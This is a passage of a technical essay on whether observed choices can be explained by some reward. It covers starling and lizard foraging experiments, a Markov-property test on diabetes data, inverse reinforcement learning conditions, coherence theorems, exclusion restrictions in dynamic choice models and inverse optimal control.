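| Fresh private shocks | No regular pattern | Clockwise a little more often |
| Clock or memory | Often regular | None, if the bonus is smaller than the gaps |

In the last row, we assume that each choice is strictly best given what the agent remembers. A larger bonus would change some of its choices, and we could measure how strong the preference was by how large the bonus had to be.

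### Hungry animals

Hunger is a good test case because an experimenter can change it. *Fatness and fitness* models an animal that can rest or forage. Foraging brings food but also a risk of meeting a predator, and resting brings neither. If switching between the two carries no extra risk, the best policy is to forage when energy reserves are below a single threshold and rest when they are above it. Luck in finding food moves the reserves up and down, so the animal appears to dither. Someone who recorded only its location would see it make different choices in the same state.

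*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) tested whether unobserved differences in hunger could explain reports of irrational choices by animals. In those reports, adding a poor third option, called a decoy, changed how animals chose between the original two. Some researchers had concluded that animals, like people, judge an option by comparing it with the others available. Hunger could also explain the change, because an animal has to learn about a decoy by eating from it, which can leave it hungrier or better fed.

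The experimenters trained European starlings on two main options. One gave more food after a longer delay and the other gave less food sooner, but both gave the same amount of food per second of delay. Because a 60-second pause separated the feeding opportunities, the larger option gave more food in the long run. Each bird trained twice, with a different decoy each time, and one decoy led to higher food intake than the other.

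The experimenters did not correct this difference in intake in one group of six birds, which tended to prefer the larger option more strongly after training with the poorer decoy (p = 0.06, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the decoys had no effect). In a second group of six, they gave extra food to equalize intake and found no difference in preference (p = 0.68). They also fed birds different amounts without using decoys, and the hungrier birds again preferred the larger option more strongly (p < 0.01).

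The groups were small, and the first group's result falls just short of the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the contrast between the two groups alone is weak evidence. The timing supports it, because the first group's preference for the larger option grew faster over a session with the poorer decoy (p = 0.006), as we would expect if the difference in hunger was building up. The second group showed no such difference. The experiment without decoys also shows that hunger alone can produce the shift.

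Hunger explains why the starlings' preferences shifted, but not why they were mixed. Even at a given level of intake, the birds sometimes chose the option that gave less food in the long run. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that an animal may need to keep sampling an inferior option in case it improves, and may do so less often when it has more to lose by sampling. If so, the state would also have to include what the bird knows about each option and how recently it tried each one.

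They also reinterpret an earlier experiment on grey jays. One group had first chosen between one raisin and three, and another between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 meters inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 meters inside, where a bird might feel less safe. The second group was more willing to go deeper for three raisins. The original researchers attributed this to biased judgment, but the first group had already collected about 62 raisins per bird and the second only 25, so the second group may have had more to gain from taking a risk. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody had controlled the birds' food stores to test it.

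Hunger can be a weak explanation when it is offered only after the fact, because it doesn't always shift choices in the same direction. Schuck-Paim and colleagues note that some other experiments found hungrier animals to be more impatient, not less. The starling experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the birds' food intake directly and predicted when the effect should disappear.

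*Psammophilus dorsalis*, a tropical lizard, also changes its choices with hunger. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, well-fed lizards chose a constant food supply 9.9 times on average and a variable one 7.3 times. After 48 hours without food, the averages were 7.5 and 10. Once hunger is recorded, the apparent reversal becomes two separate preferences. But as with the starlings, choices within each condition are still quite mixed.

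An agent can split its choices because two options are tied or nearly tied, without any hidden variable. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey named Ada that chose twice between each pair of foods. When she was full, she usually picked the same food both times, but she split her choices between apple and sweet potato, and between sweet potato and white bread. Hungrier monkeys were more consistent. A full monkey may care little which food it gets, so Ada's split choices could reflect ties or near-ties. Two choices per pair are too few to distinguish an exact tie from a slight preference with some noise. Offering a little extra apple and repeating the choice many times might distinguish them.

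### Testing whether the state is complete

An observer can also check the list of states without looking for inconsistent choices. If the list is complete, then once the observer knows the present state and action, the past should not help to predict what happens next. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test of this property in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*.

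The test uses two machine-learning models. The forward model predicts the next state from the present state and action. The backward model uses the same information to guess the previous state and action. If the Markov property holds, the errors of the two models should be uncorrelated, because the past adds no information about the future beyond what the present already gives. The test computes this correlation for 100 random transformations of the data at several time lags and takes the largest value. It rejects the Markov property if that value is larger than chance would explain.

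Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, divided into hours. The state consisted of average blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and intensity of exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. These measurements can leave out a lot. For example, two hours may have the same state even though the patient injected insulin shortly before only one of them.

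The researchers started with one hour of measurements as the state and added earlier hours, with their insulin doses, until they could no longer reject the Markov property. With one, two, three and four hours, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. Using a threshold of 0.01, they chose four hours. Failing to reject the Markov property doesn't prove that it holds, so a fifth hour might still matter.

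They then used half of the six patients to find a good insulin policy and the other half to estimate its value, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. The estimated value was −90.82 with a one-hour state and −52.57 with a four-hour state, the best of the ten lengths they tried. Longer histories did somewhat worse, with values between −54.85 and −65.08. Extra history adds noise to the policy, which can make a longer state worse.

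The test also performed well on simulated patients whose glucose was known to depend on the past four hours. The researchers ran it 500 times for each of several settings. When the state included at least four hours of history, the test raised false alarms at about the intended rate in almost all settings. When the state included less, the test detected the missing history more often as the number of patients grew.

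The researchers also tried the test on a problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and an agent listens for it, hearing the correct side 70 percent of the time. The tiger's position affects every observation, so no single earlier observation contains all the missing information. With a threshold of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost every setting. When the researchers added the tiger's true position to the state, rejections fell to about the rate expected by chance.

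A rejection is a good reason to add to the state, but a pass doesn't show that the agent's reward depends only on what we recorded. The test examines how the recorded state changes, not what the agent wants. In the ring, the next room always depends only on the present room and the direction of the step, so a list of three rooms would pass even if the agent had a deadline or was getting hungrier. The test also assumes that the recorded actions depend only on the current state, which is exactly what is in doubt when an agent seems to choose differently in one state.

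### When no state recurs

Adding variables to the state makes inconsistent choices harder to detect, because the test needs the agent to face the same state at least twice and each added variable makes that rarer. The ring has three rooms, but after 20 steps from room 1 an agent could have any of more than a million histories. Pitis makes the same point about computation, since the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the history we include.

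If the state includes the agent's whole history, the agent never returns to a state within a single run, so no two of its choices can conflict. A reward of 1 for the action it took after each history makes its behavior strictly optimal, so no behavior can fail the test. Restarting the agent would help, since its first choice could differ between runs. But someone determined to save the hypothesis could count earlier runs as part of the history too.

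An observer can avoid this by fixing the list of states in advance and adding only variables that someone can measure or change, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues did with food. The observer can also restrict how the reward may depend on memory. In Pitis's example the weight on play falls every day, so the enlarged state never recurs either, but the model still excludes some behavior. Play keeps losing value relative to work, so an agent that has switched to work should never switch back. An agent that plays, works and then plays again contradicts the model, whatever positive values we give to a day of work and a day of play. If the reward could depend on the history in any way, some reward would fit that agent too.

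## When do circular choices rule out every non-trivial reward?

An agent can choose in a circle while always doing the same thing in the same state, as the agent that always goes clockwise does. A reward for clockwise steps makes each of its choices strictly optimal. But if the reward can depend only on the room, the choices conflict with each other, and no non-trivial reward explains them.

### Around the ring

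With a state-only reward, both actions in a room bring the same immediate reward, so the better action is the one that leads to the room with the higher value. Let V(s) be the best value the agent can get from room s. In room 1, the agent goes to room 2 when it could have gone to room 3. If that choice is optimal, V(2) ≥ V(3). In room 2 it goes to room 3 rather than room 1, so V(3) ≥ V(1). In room 3 it goes to room 1 rather than room 2, so V(1) ≥ V(2). Together, these give

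V(2) ≥ V(3) ≥ V(1) ≥ V(2).

All three values must therefore be equal. The reward for a room is its value minus 0.9 times the value of the best next room, so the reward must also be constant across the rooms.

An observer needs only three steps of the record to reach this conclusion. What the agent does afterwards doesn't matter, because V already accounts for the best possible continuation.

The agent chooses between each pair of rooms in exactly one room, so a policy for the ring consists of three pairwise choices. Only two of the eight policies, always clockwise and always anticlockwise, make these choices circular. Each of the other six ranks the rooms, and some state-only reward strictly rationalizes it. We can construct such a reward by giving higher-ranked rooms higher values, then subtracting from each room's value 0.9 times the value of the room where the agent goes next. For example,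 an agent that walks from room 1 to room 2 and then moves back and forth between rooms 2 and 3 ranks room 2 first, room 3 second and room 1 last. If we give room 2 a value of 2, room 3 a value of 1 and room 1 a value of 0, the rewards are −1.8 for room 1, 1.1 for room 2 and −0.8 for room 3.

### The condition for state-only rewards

Ng and Russell characterized all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and their condition for state-only rewards covers environments of any finite size. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows policy π, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state. Let P_a be the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. R is the list of rewards and V is the list of values under π. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what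 comes next:

V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The inverse exists because γ is below 1, and it equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. Each row of the inverse gives the discounted count of visits to each state from one starting state.

The policy is optimal if the agent can't gain by taking another action once and then returning to the policy. Longer departures need no separate check, because if no single departure helps, V satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one solution. For every action a, we therefore need

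R + γP_πV ≥ R + γP_aV

in every state. R is the same on both sides because the reward doesn't depend on the action. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition by canceling it. If γ is positive, what remains is P_πV ≥ P_aV. Replacing V by its formula gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

For the agent that always goes clockwise, the only alternative is anticlockwise, so there is one inequality for each room:

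- Room 1: −0.33 r(1) + 0.70 r(2) − 0.37 r(3) ≥ 0
- Room 2: −0.37 r(1) − 0.33 r(2) + 0.70 r(3) ≥ 0
- Room 3: 0.70 r(1) − 0.37 r(2) − 0.33 r(3) ≥ 0

The three left sides add up to zero, so one can be positive only if another is negative. All three must be zero, which happens only if the rewards are equal.

A reward of 1 for room 2 alone fails in rooms 2 and 3. It fails in room 2, even though an optimal agent could leave by either exit, because in the inequality the agent goes back to walking clockwise after its one departure. It would then return to room 2 in one step from room 1, but in two from room 3.

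The discount factor γ affects the numbers in these inequalities but not whether a non-constant reward can satisfy them. Any list of values V corresponds to exactly one list of rewards R, and V is constant only if R is. We can therefore look for a suitable V using P_πV ≥ P_aV, which doesn't contain γ. An observer can run the test without knowing γ, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1.

If moves are deterministic, each choice implies that the next state is worth at least as much as any other state the agent could have moved to. If these preferences contain no cycle, a state-only reward can make every choice strictly better than the alternatives. States in a cycle must have equal values. If chains of preference lead from every state to every other, only constant rewards are consistent with the choices.

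### Ties, chance and estimation errors

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the condition geometrically. The coefficients in each inequality define a point, and a reward fits if all the points lie on one side of a flat surface through zero. They distinguish policies that are strictly optimal under some reward, policies that are optimal only with ties, and policies that no non-zero reward makes optimal. By that definition, the last group is empty, because a constant reward of 5 satisfies every inequality just as 0 does. If we read "non-zero" as "non-constant", the classification works, and the last group includes "always clockwise".

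Linear inequalities also reveal conflicts that are not simple cycles. Suppose an agent chooses outcome C over A in one state and C over B in another. In a third state, it chooses a fair coin toss between A and B over C. The first two choices mean C is worth at least as much as either A or B, and the third means the average value of A and B is at least the value of C. So all three must have the same value, although the agent never chose A or B directly over C.

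An observer often has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Komanduru and Honorio point out that this makes a policy that is optimal only with ties hard to classify, since a tiny error can turn a tie into a strict preference or a contradiction. They conclude that no finite amount of data would be enough for these policies. The result for "always clockwise" is more robust. Suppose one clockwise step in ten went the wrong way. The choice in room 1 would then imply 0.9V(2) + 0.1V(3) ≥ V(3), which still means V(2) ≥ V(3), and the same reasoning applies in the other rooms.

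### State-only rewards for agents that choose at random

For agents that get an entropy bonus, Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a reward that doesn't depend on actions. In their general formula, each choice of values v gives one reward for every state and action. If the reward depends only on the state, the formula must give the same number for all actions there. For any two actions a and b, this requires

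λ [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)] v(s′),

where the sum runs over s′ and the same v has to work in every state.

In the ring, the left side is λ times the log-odds of going clockwise, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the clockwise probability to the anticlockwise probability. The three right sides are γ(v(2) − v(3)), γ(v(3) − v(1)) and γ(v(1) − v(2)). These sum to zero, so the three log-odds must also sum to zero, and the odds must multiply to 1.

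An agent that goes clockwise 80 percent of the time has 4-to-1 odds of going clockwise in each room. The product of these odds across the three rooms is 64, so no state-only reward, not even a constant one, explains its behavior.

If the agent went clockwise 80 percent of the time in rooms 1 and 2 but only one time in 17 in room 3, the odds of going clockwise would be 4, 4 and 1/16, which multiply to 1. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 4.47 and 1.70 for the three rooms produce this behavior.

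This test is much stricter than the one for exact maximizers, which six of the eight deterministic policies pass. The agent's three probabilities could take any values, but under a state-only reward, two of them determine the third, so almost any policy picked at random would fail. An observer with finite data would therefore have to allow for sampling error before rejecting the model.

If a state-only reward fits behavior in the ring, it is unique up to a constant. Cao and colleagues explain that, when moves are deterministic, this uniqueness holds exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent could move to either of them from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the ring, an agent in room 1 can move to room 2 or 3, so those rooms are linked, and the other pairs are linked in the same way.

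In a ring of four rooms, by contrast, the agent can only move from an odd-numbered room to an even-numbered one, or the reverse. It therefore always chooses either between rooms 1 and 3 or between rooms 2 and 4. If an exact maximizer always goes clockwise, its choices imply V(1) = V(3) and V(2) = V(4), but not V(1) = V(2). A reward of 1 for odd-numbered rooms and 0 for even-numbered ones therefore fits its behavior. This reward is still trivial, even though it isn't constant, because every route alternates between odd and even rooms and so has the same total.

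### Cookies, pizza and carrots

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains circular choices through stored calculations. In one example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. Only the final number earns points. From 23, the player can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay at 23.

A program can solve this game by working backwards and storing the value of each number at each turn. The value of 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest of the values of 22, 23, 25 and 70 at turn 6. This rule holds however many points each final number earns. If the stored values break it anywhere, they are wrong for every way of awarding points. We can detect this from five stored values without knowing the player's goal.

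Usually an observer sees only an agent's choices, not its stored values, and has to work out whether any values would fit those choices. Wentworth imagines an agent that chooses a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot, and a carrot over a cookie. Whether any values fit these choices depends on how the agent must handle ties.

One possibility is to require the agent to choose randomly between equally good options. An agent that never chooses randomly then has no ties, so its choices imply

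V(cookie) > V(pizza) > V(carrot) > V(cookie).

No values can satisfy this, not even equal ones. If the agent may break ties however it likes, each ">" becomes "≥", and the three foods must have the same value. But the agent's other choices could still have a non-trivial explanation, since it might value all three foods equally and prefer any of them to going hungry. A circle of preferences rules out differences in value only among the things in the circle, so ruling out every non-trivial explanation requires enough overlapping circles.

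### Rewards only for the final state

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, make this precise for an agent that values only its final state. The agent takes a fixed number of steps in a deterministic environment, and its policy may depend on the current state and the time. The value of ending in state s at time T is u(s).

According to their theorem, some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value. These are exactly the policies whose inconsistent revealed preferences connect all the final states, directly or through a chain.

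One example is an agent that can move from any state to any other at each step but always stays where it is. If it starts in state A, it ends in A although it could have ended anywhere, so A must be one of the best final states. The same is true of every other state. All final states must be equally good, so no non-trivial goal about the final state explains why the agent stays put. A reward for each step of standing still would explain it.

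The proof computes V backwards from the final time T, where V(s,T) = u(s). At any earlier time t, V(s,t) is the highest V(s′,t+1) among the states s′ the agent can reach in one step. A policy is optimal if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value.

Suppose that at time t − 1 the agent could move to either A or B from each of two states. The policy moves to A from one state and to B from the other. The move to A implies V(A,t) ≥ V(B,t), and the move to B implies V(B,t) ≥ V(A,t), so the two values are equal.

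Let F(A) be the final state reached by following the policy from A. Because the policy is optimal and there are no rewards along the way, u(F(A)) = V(A,t). The same holds for B. The inconsistency at time t implies V(A,t) = V(B,t), so u(F(A)) = u(F(B)). If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, they must all have the same value.

This direction of the proof is sound, but the converse needs repair. Wentworth and Lorell group together the final states that must have equal value, then rank the groups by revealed preference and use the ranks as values. The ranking works only if the groups form no cycle. They reason that any cycle would be another inconsistency, but their definition of an inconsistency covers only opposite choices between the same two states.

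The ring of three rooms is a counterexample when only one step is left. The clockwise agent chooses room 2 over room 3, room 3 over room 1, and room 1 over room 2. It never makes opposite choices between the same two rooms, because each pair is available from only one room. By the literal definition, then, it has no inconsistent preferences, but its choices fit only if all three rooms have the same final value.

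The theorem holds if we count longer cycles as inconsistencies too. Let X → Y mean that from some state and time, the policy ends in X although the agent could have reached Y. The policy is optimal exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every such arrow. Suppose that for some pair X and Y, no chain of arrows leads from X to Y. We can then assign a value of 0 to X and every final state that a chain from X reaches, and 1 to the rest, including Y. No arrow leads from a state with value 0 to a state with value 1, so the policy is optimal under these non-uniform values.

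The ring of four rooms also shows that values can differ between rooms without explaining any choice. Suppose the agent has one step left and only odd-numbered rooms have a value of 1. If it starts in an even-numbered room, it gets that value whichever way it turns, and if it starts in an odd-numbered room, it can't get it at all. The agent therefore never chooses between outcomes with different values.

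The theorem also assumes that we know what the agent would do from every state at every time. A single run can't contradict the model, because we can give a value of 1 to the state where the run ended and 0 to all others. The observer has to start the agent in several states or know its policy some other way.

The test becomes stricter as the reward moves further from the choice. For each form of reward, the table counts the ring's eight stationary deterministic policies by the best explanation that form allows.

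| What the reward may depend on | Some reward is strict | Non-trivial rewards fit, but only with ties | Only trivial rewards fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room and action, at every step | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Room, at every step | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Final room only, after two or more steps | 0 | 6 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the agent that moves back and forth between rooms 2 and 3 ends in either one, depending on how many steps remain, so both must be equally good places to end. A value of 1 for ending anywhere except room 1 fits its behavior, but only with ties.

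Philosophers and economists often criticize circular preferences with a money pump, in which a trader charges the agent a little for each swap around the circle. Critics answer that such traders are rare and that a real person would soon notice. Wentworth and Lorell reply that their theorem doesn't involve trading. The agent's ordinary choices alone rule out any non-uniform values over final states.

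### When routes never meet

Two choices can conflict only if the agent can reach the same outcomes by different routes. This never happens in a tree-shaped environment, where paths branch but never rejoin. Each outcome lies at the end of exactly one path, so we can explain any path as the best way to reach its outcome. We can even explain a complete policy for the tree, because a choice at one fork never offers the same next states as a choice at another, and for the same reason the state-only condition rules out no policy there.

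A state that includes the whole history always produces a tree. For example, if the state of a program that writes text is everything it has written so far, it would pass the test whatever it wrote.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that the objection about trees is technically correct. A similar objection from physics is that if physical laws preserve all information, every action leaves some trace in the exact final positions and speeds of the particles. A wish never to use one's little finger would then be equivalent to a very complicated wish about those particles years later. Wentworth and Lorell answer that their theorem assumes an agent that can see the whole state at every step, and no real agent can see every particle. People can usually reach the same measurable result in several ways. Someone who cares only about what a ledger contains in 2050 could do as they like for years and then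 change the entry.

Splitting outcomes by route has the same effect as using a tree. Suppose an agent goes to room A when it enters a building by the front door and to room B when it enters by the side door, although it can reach both rooms from either door. If only the final room matters, A and B must be equally good. But if "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" count as different outcomes, a bonus for walking straight ahead can explain both choices. Wentworth and Lorell agree that this is why they let only the final state count. They ask whether the agent maximizes a value that depends only on certain specified things.

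Wentworth and Lorell concede that their proof doesn't hold when the agent is uncertain about its present state, because an agent that doesn't know where it is can't choose an action according to its true state. Moves with uncertain results are easier to handle, because we can replace the value of the next state with its expected value.

For example, suppose the lights are off in the ring and the agent has one step left. It wants only to end in room 2. It believes there is a 40 percent chance that it is in room 1, and a 30 percent chance each for rooms 2 and 3. Going clockwise reaches room 2 from room 1, and going anticlockwise reaches it from room 3, so the agent should go clockwise. An observer who can see in the dark and repeats the experiment in every room will record a circle of choices and would conclude that the agent has no preference among the final rooms, although it strongly prefers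 room 2.

### Circles of small mistakes

Real agents are rarely exactly optimal, and Wentworth and Lorell sketch a version of their argument that allows for this. If an agent may lose up to ε at each choice, then choosing A over B shows only that V(A) ≥ V(B) − ε. If it also chooses B over A elsewhere, the two values need not be equal, but they can differ by at most ε. The losses can also add up over the remaining steps.

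Small mistakes also add up around a cycle. With one step left in the ring, the clockwise agent's choices imply V(2) ≥ V(3) − ε, V(3) ≥ V(1) − ε and V(1) ≥ V(2) − ε, so room 1 could be worth up to 2ε more than room 2. In a cycle of n outcomes, the largest possible difference is (n − 1)ε. If ε is 0.1, two opposite choices between the same pair limit the difference to 0.1, but a cycle of 100 outcomes allows a difference of 9.9. An agent whose choices form a long cycle of small mistakes can therefore still value some outcomes in it much more than others.

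## What can be tested if the reward is assumed to have a certain shape?

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is often too strict, because actions can take effort, like walking, or cost money, like repairs. Economists and engineers have found weaker assumptions that still rule out some behavior. They may assume that an action has the same reward in two states, that the reward is quadratic, or that returns diminish.

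### Two states with the same payoff

The manager who replaces 10 percent of new bus engines and 50 percent of worn ones could have any discount factor, as long as we are free to choose the rewards for running each kind of engine. We can limit this choice with an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that an action has the same immediate reward in two states, even if the agent's prospects differ between them. Abbring and Daljord show that one such restriction leads to an equation in which only the discount factor is unknown.

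To derive it, take an agent with private shocks of scale 1 and two actions. Action 0 has a reward of zero in every state, and the reward for action a is unknown. Let L(s) be the log-odds of choosing a in state s, which equals the difference between the two action values. Let m(s) = −log π(0|s). This is how much more the state is worth, before the agent sees its shocks, than action 0 is worth there. The value of a state is then

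V(s) = m(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,0) V(s′).

We can observe m and the transition probabilities, so we can solve for V at any γ without knowing the rewards. The log-odds are

L(s) = r(s,a) + γF(s), where F(s) = Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,0)] V(s′).

If r(x,a) = r(y,a) for two states x and y, subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

L(x) − L(y) = γ [F(x) − F(y)].

If no γ from 0 up to 1 solves this equation, the model is refuted.

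For the bus manager, let replacing the engine be action 0, and assume that running a new engine gives the same reward as running a worn one. The left side is 2.20 − 0 = 2.20. Running always leads to a worn engine next month and replacing always leads to a new one, so F is the same in both states. The right side is therefore zero, and no discount factor makes the two sides equal.

Abbring and Daljord note that the same happens in every model with two states and two actions. If neither action's reward differs between the states, the state never affects what the agent gets, now or later, so the agent has no reason to choose differently in each. Any difference in its choice probabilities between the states, however small, refutes the model. This result depends on assuming that the reward for action 0 is the same in both states. In a single environment without exclusion restrictions, setting that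 reward to zero doesn't limit which choices the model can explain, but here it does. If a warranty made the reward for replacing a worn engine 2.20 higher than the reward for replacing a new one, the model would fit the manager's choices perfectly.

With three states, an exclusion restriction can fit the data and also reveal the discount factor. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, a worker is a novice, a learner or seasoned. Working raises her experience by one level with probability 0.75, unless she is already seasoned, and not working lowers it by one level with probability 0.5, unless she is a novice. Work pays −0.5 for novices and learners and 0.5 for seasoned workers. With a discount factor of 0.8, she works 44 percent of the time as a novice, 56 percent as a learner and 71 percent when seasoned. The learner works more than the novice because she is closer to the higher pay and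 has experience to lose. An observer who assumes only that work pays novices and learners the same can recover the discount factor of 0.8, because no other value solves the resulting equation.

Abbring and Daljord show that a stronger response to future prospects doesn't always mean a more patient agent. In another three-state example, the agent chooses action a 50 percent of the time in the first state and 49 percent in the second, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit these choices. A more patient agent gives the future more weight, but patience also changes how much the future differs between the two states, and these effects can offset each other.

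If the 49 percent in that example becomes 48, with everything else the same, no discount factor fits. The left side of the equation rises from 0.04 to 0.08, while the right side never gets much above 0.04. A test like this can require a lot of data, since an observer would need roughly 10,000 choices in the second state to tell 48 percent from 49 with reasonable confidence.

Two exclusion restrictions make the test stricter, because the same discount factor has to solve both equations. Abbring and Daljord give an example in which 0.17 and 0.90 solve one equation and 0.07 and 0.90 solve the other, so only 0.90 solves both. They then add sampling errors too small to change any choice probability at two decimal places. The solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. No discount factor now solves both, so an observer who ignored sampling error would reject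 a true model. Allowing for the error gives two ranges of acceptable discount factors, from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91.

Researchers have applied the idea to textbooks. A book's resale price affects what a student can expect to get for it later, but not how useful it is now. Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain that ignoring the resale price is evidence that buyers are short-sighted.

Another case is American drug insurance. Under the plan that Abbring and Daljord describe, patients paid 25 percent of their costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A short-sighted patient would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead would start earlier when close to that limit late in the year. The exclusion restriction is that a drug brings the same benefit at two levels of past spending below $2,510. This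 may not hold, because people who have already spent more are probably sicker and may need the drug more.

### Quadratic costs

Control engineers asked early on which goals could explain a given policy. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) worked backwards from an optimal policy to its criterion in some simple cases. In 1964 Kalman found a general condition for linear feedback, in which the correction is proportional to the error.

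In one dimension, let x be a machine's distance from its target and u the control. The distance changes at the rate

dx/dt = fx + u, with u = −kx.

The number f describes what the machine does without control. If f is positive, errors grow by themselves. The gain k describes how strongly the controller responds, and the law is stable, meaning that errors die out, if k is greater than f. We want to know whether this law minimizes some cost of the form

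∫ (qx² + u²) dt, with q ≥ 0.

The reward is minus this cost, so it depends only on the current state and action. The number q sets how much errors matter compared with effort. For a machine with several state variables, x is a list, a matrix F replaces f, and a list g describes how the single control affects each variable. The cost of errors can then be any quadratic function of x that is never negative.

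Kalman's result is that a stable law is optimal for some such cost if and only if

|1 + k(iωI − F)⁻¹g| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω,

where i is the square root of −1. The expression between the bars is called the return difference. To see what it means, imagine cutting the feedback loop at one point and sending in a signal that oscillates at frequency ω. The signal passes through the machine and the controller and comes back altered. The return difference is the signal sent in minus the signal that comes back, as a multiple of the signal sent in. If its size is above 1, feedback reduces the effect of variations in the machine's parts at that frequency, and if it is below 1, feedback makes the effect larger. So a stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when feedback never makes things worse at any frequency. Kalman saw this as a link between optimal control and the older view of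 feedback as a way to make machines less sensitive to their components.

In one dimension, the squared size of the return difference is

(ω² + (k − f)²) / (ω² + f²),

which is at least 1 at every frequency if (k − f)² ≥ f². Solving the optimal control problem gives the same answer, since the gain k is optimal for q = k² − 2fk. The table compares three stable laws for a machine with f = 1 that starts at a distance of 1 from its target.

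| Gain k | Return difference at frequency 0 (size) | Total squared effort | Total squared error | Required q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3 |

A gain of 3 passes Kalman's test and a gain of 1.5 fails. The weaker controller uses as much total effort as the stronger one because it lets the error last longer, and its total squared error is four times as large. It could be optimal only if q were negative, which would make errors desirable. A gain of 2 is the borderline case, where q = 0. It uses the least effort of any control law that brings the machine back to its target, though doing nothing and letting the error grow would take even less effort and so be better when q = 0.

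The condition also depends on treating time as continuous. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a separate criterion for systems that move in steps. Suppose a driver is 1 meter from the center of the lane and corrects by 1.5 times the error at each step, taking the error from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25. A driver who corrects by half the error takes it from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, with the same squared errors and a third of the effort. The first driver's rule is therefore not optimal for any cost that counts effort and squared error. In the one-dimensional continuous case, the gain (the ratio of correction to error) can be too low to be optimal for any such cost, but it can't be too high.

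A control law can fail Kalman's test because the cost has separate terms for errors and effort, with no term that multiplies x by u. Requiring only that the cost be quadratic would not be restrictive enough, since (u + 1.5x)² is also quadratic and is zero whenever the controller follows the law with a gain of 1.5. That law is trivially optimal under this cost, just as going clockwise is under a reward for clockwise steps.

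### Diminishing returns

In the theory of optimal growth, a planner has a stock of capital x and chooses the next period's stock y. The reward r(x,y) is what people can consume or enjoy now, so it depends on both the state x and the action y. Economists usually assume that r is concave, a precise form of diminishing returns in which the reward of the average of two plans is at least the average of their rewards.

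If the planner discounts the future heavily enough, the optimal policy under a concave reward can be of any type, even though concavity seems to favor steady growth over wild swings. Boldrin and Montrucchio proved this in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* (1986). For any twice differentiable rule that gives the next stock as a function of the present one, they construct a growth problem in which that rule is optimal.

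We can do this for an erratic rule. Let x be the stock as a fraction of its maximum, and let the planner always choose h(x) = 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.30, the stock goes to 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.09, and it never settles into a repeating pattern. Set the discount factor to 0.04 and let

V(x) = 30x − 4.25x²

r(x,y) = V(x) − ½[y − h(x)]² − 0.04V(y).

Adding the discounted value of the next stock, 0.04V(y), cancels the last term of the reward and leaves V(x) − ½[y − h(x)]². This is highest when y = h(x), where it equals V(x), so V satisfies the Bellman equation and the erratic rule is optimal. The reward also makes economic sense in that it rises with the present stock and falls as the planner sets more aside.

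This is another way of rewarding the observed action, but the reward must also be concave, and whether it is depends on the discount factor. Subtracting 0.04V(y) adds a term that curves upward in y. When the discount factor is 0.04, the rest of the reward curves downward enough to outweigh that term. With rewards of this form and this rule, concavity fails once the discount factor exceeds about 0.042.

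If we know that the planner is more patient, concavity rules out some behavior. The best-known example is a cycle of three stocks that repeats forever. *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting* (1994) showed that with one kind of capital and a strictly concave reward, no such cycle is optimal unless the discount rate exceeds 82 percent per period, which means a discount factor below about 0.55. Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, credit the exact limit to Mitra and to Nishimura and Yano, who found it independently in 1996. The limit is

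γ < ((√5 − 1)/2)², or about 0.382.

For smooth rewards, a short argument shows where this number comes from. Let the stocks be x₁ < x₂ < x₃, and let the planner go from x₁ to x₂, from x₂ to x₃ and from x₃ back to x₁. (The argument for the reverse order is the same.) Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the slopes of the optimal value at these stocks, that is, how much a little extra capital would be worth. With a strictly concave reward, the slopes fall as the stock rises. For each pair of stocks, let

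D(i,j) = |pᵢ − pⱼ| · |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

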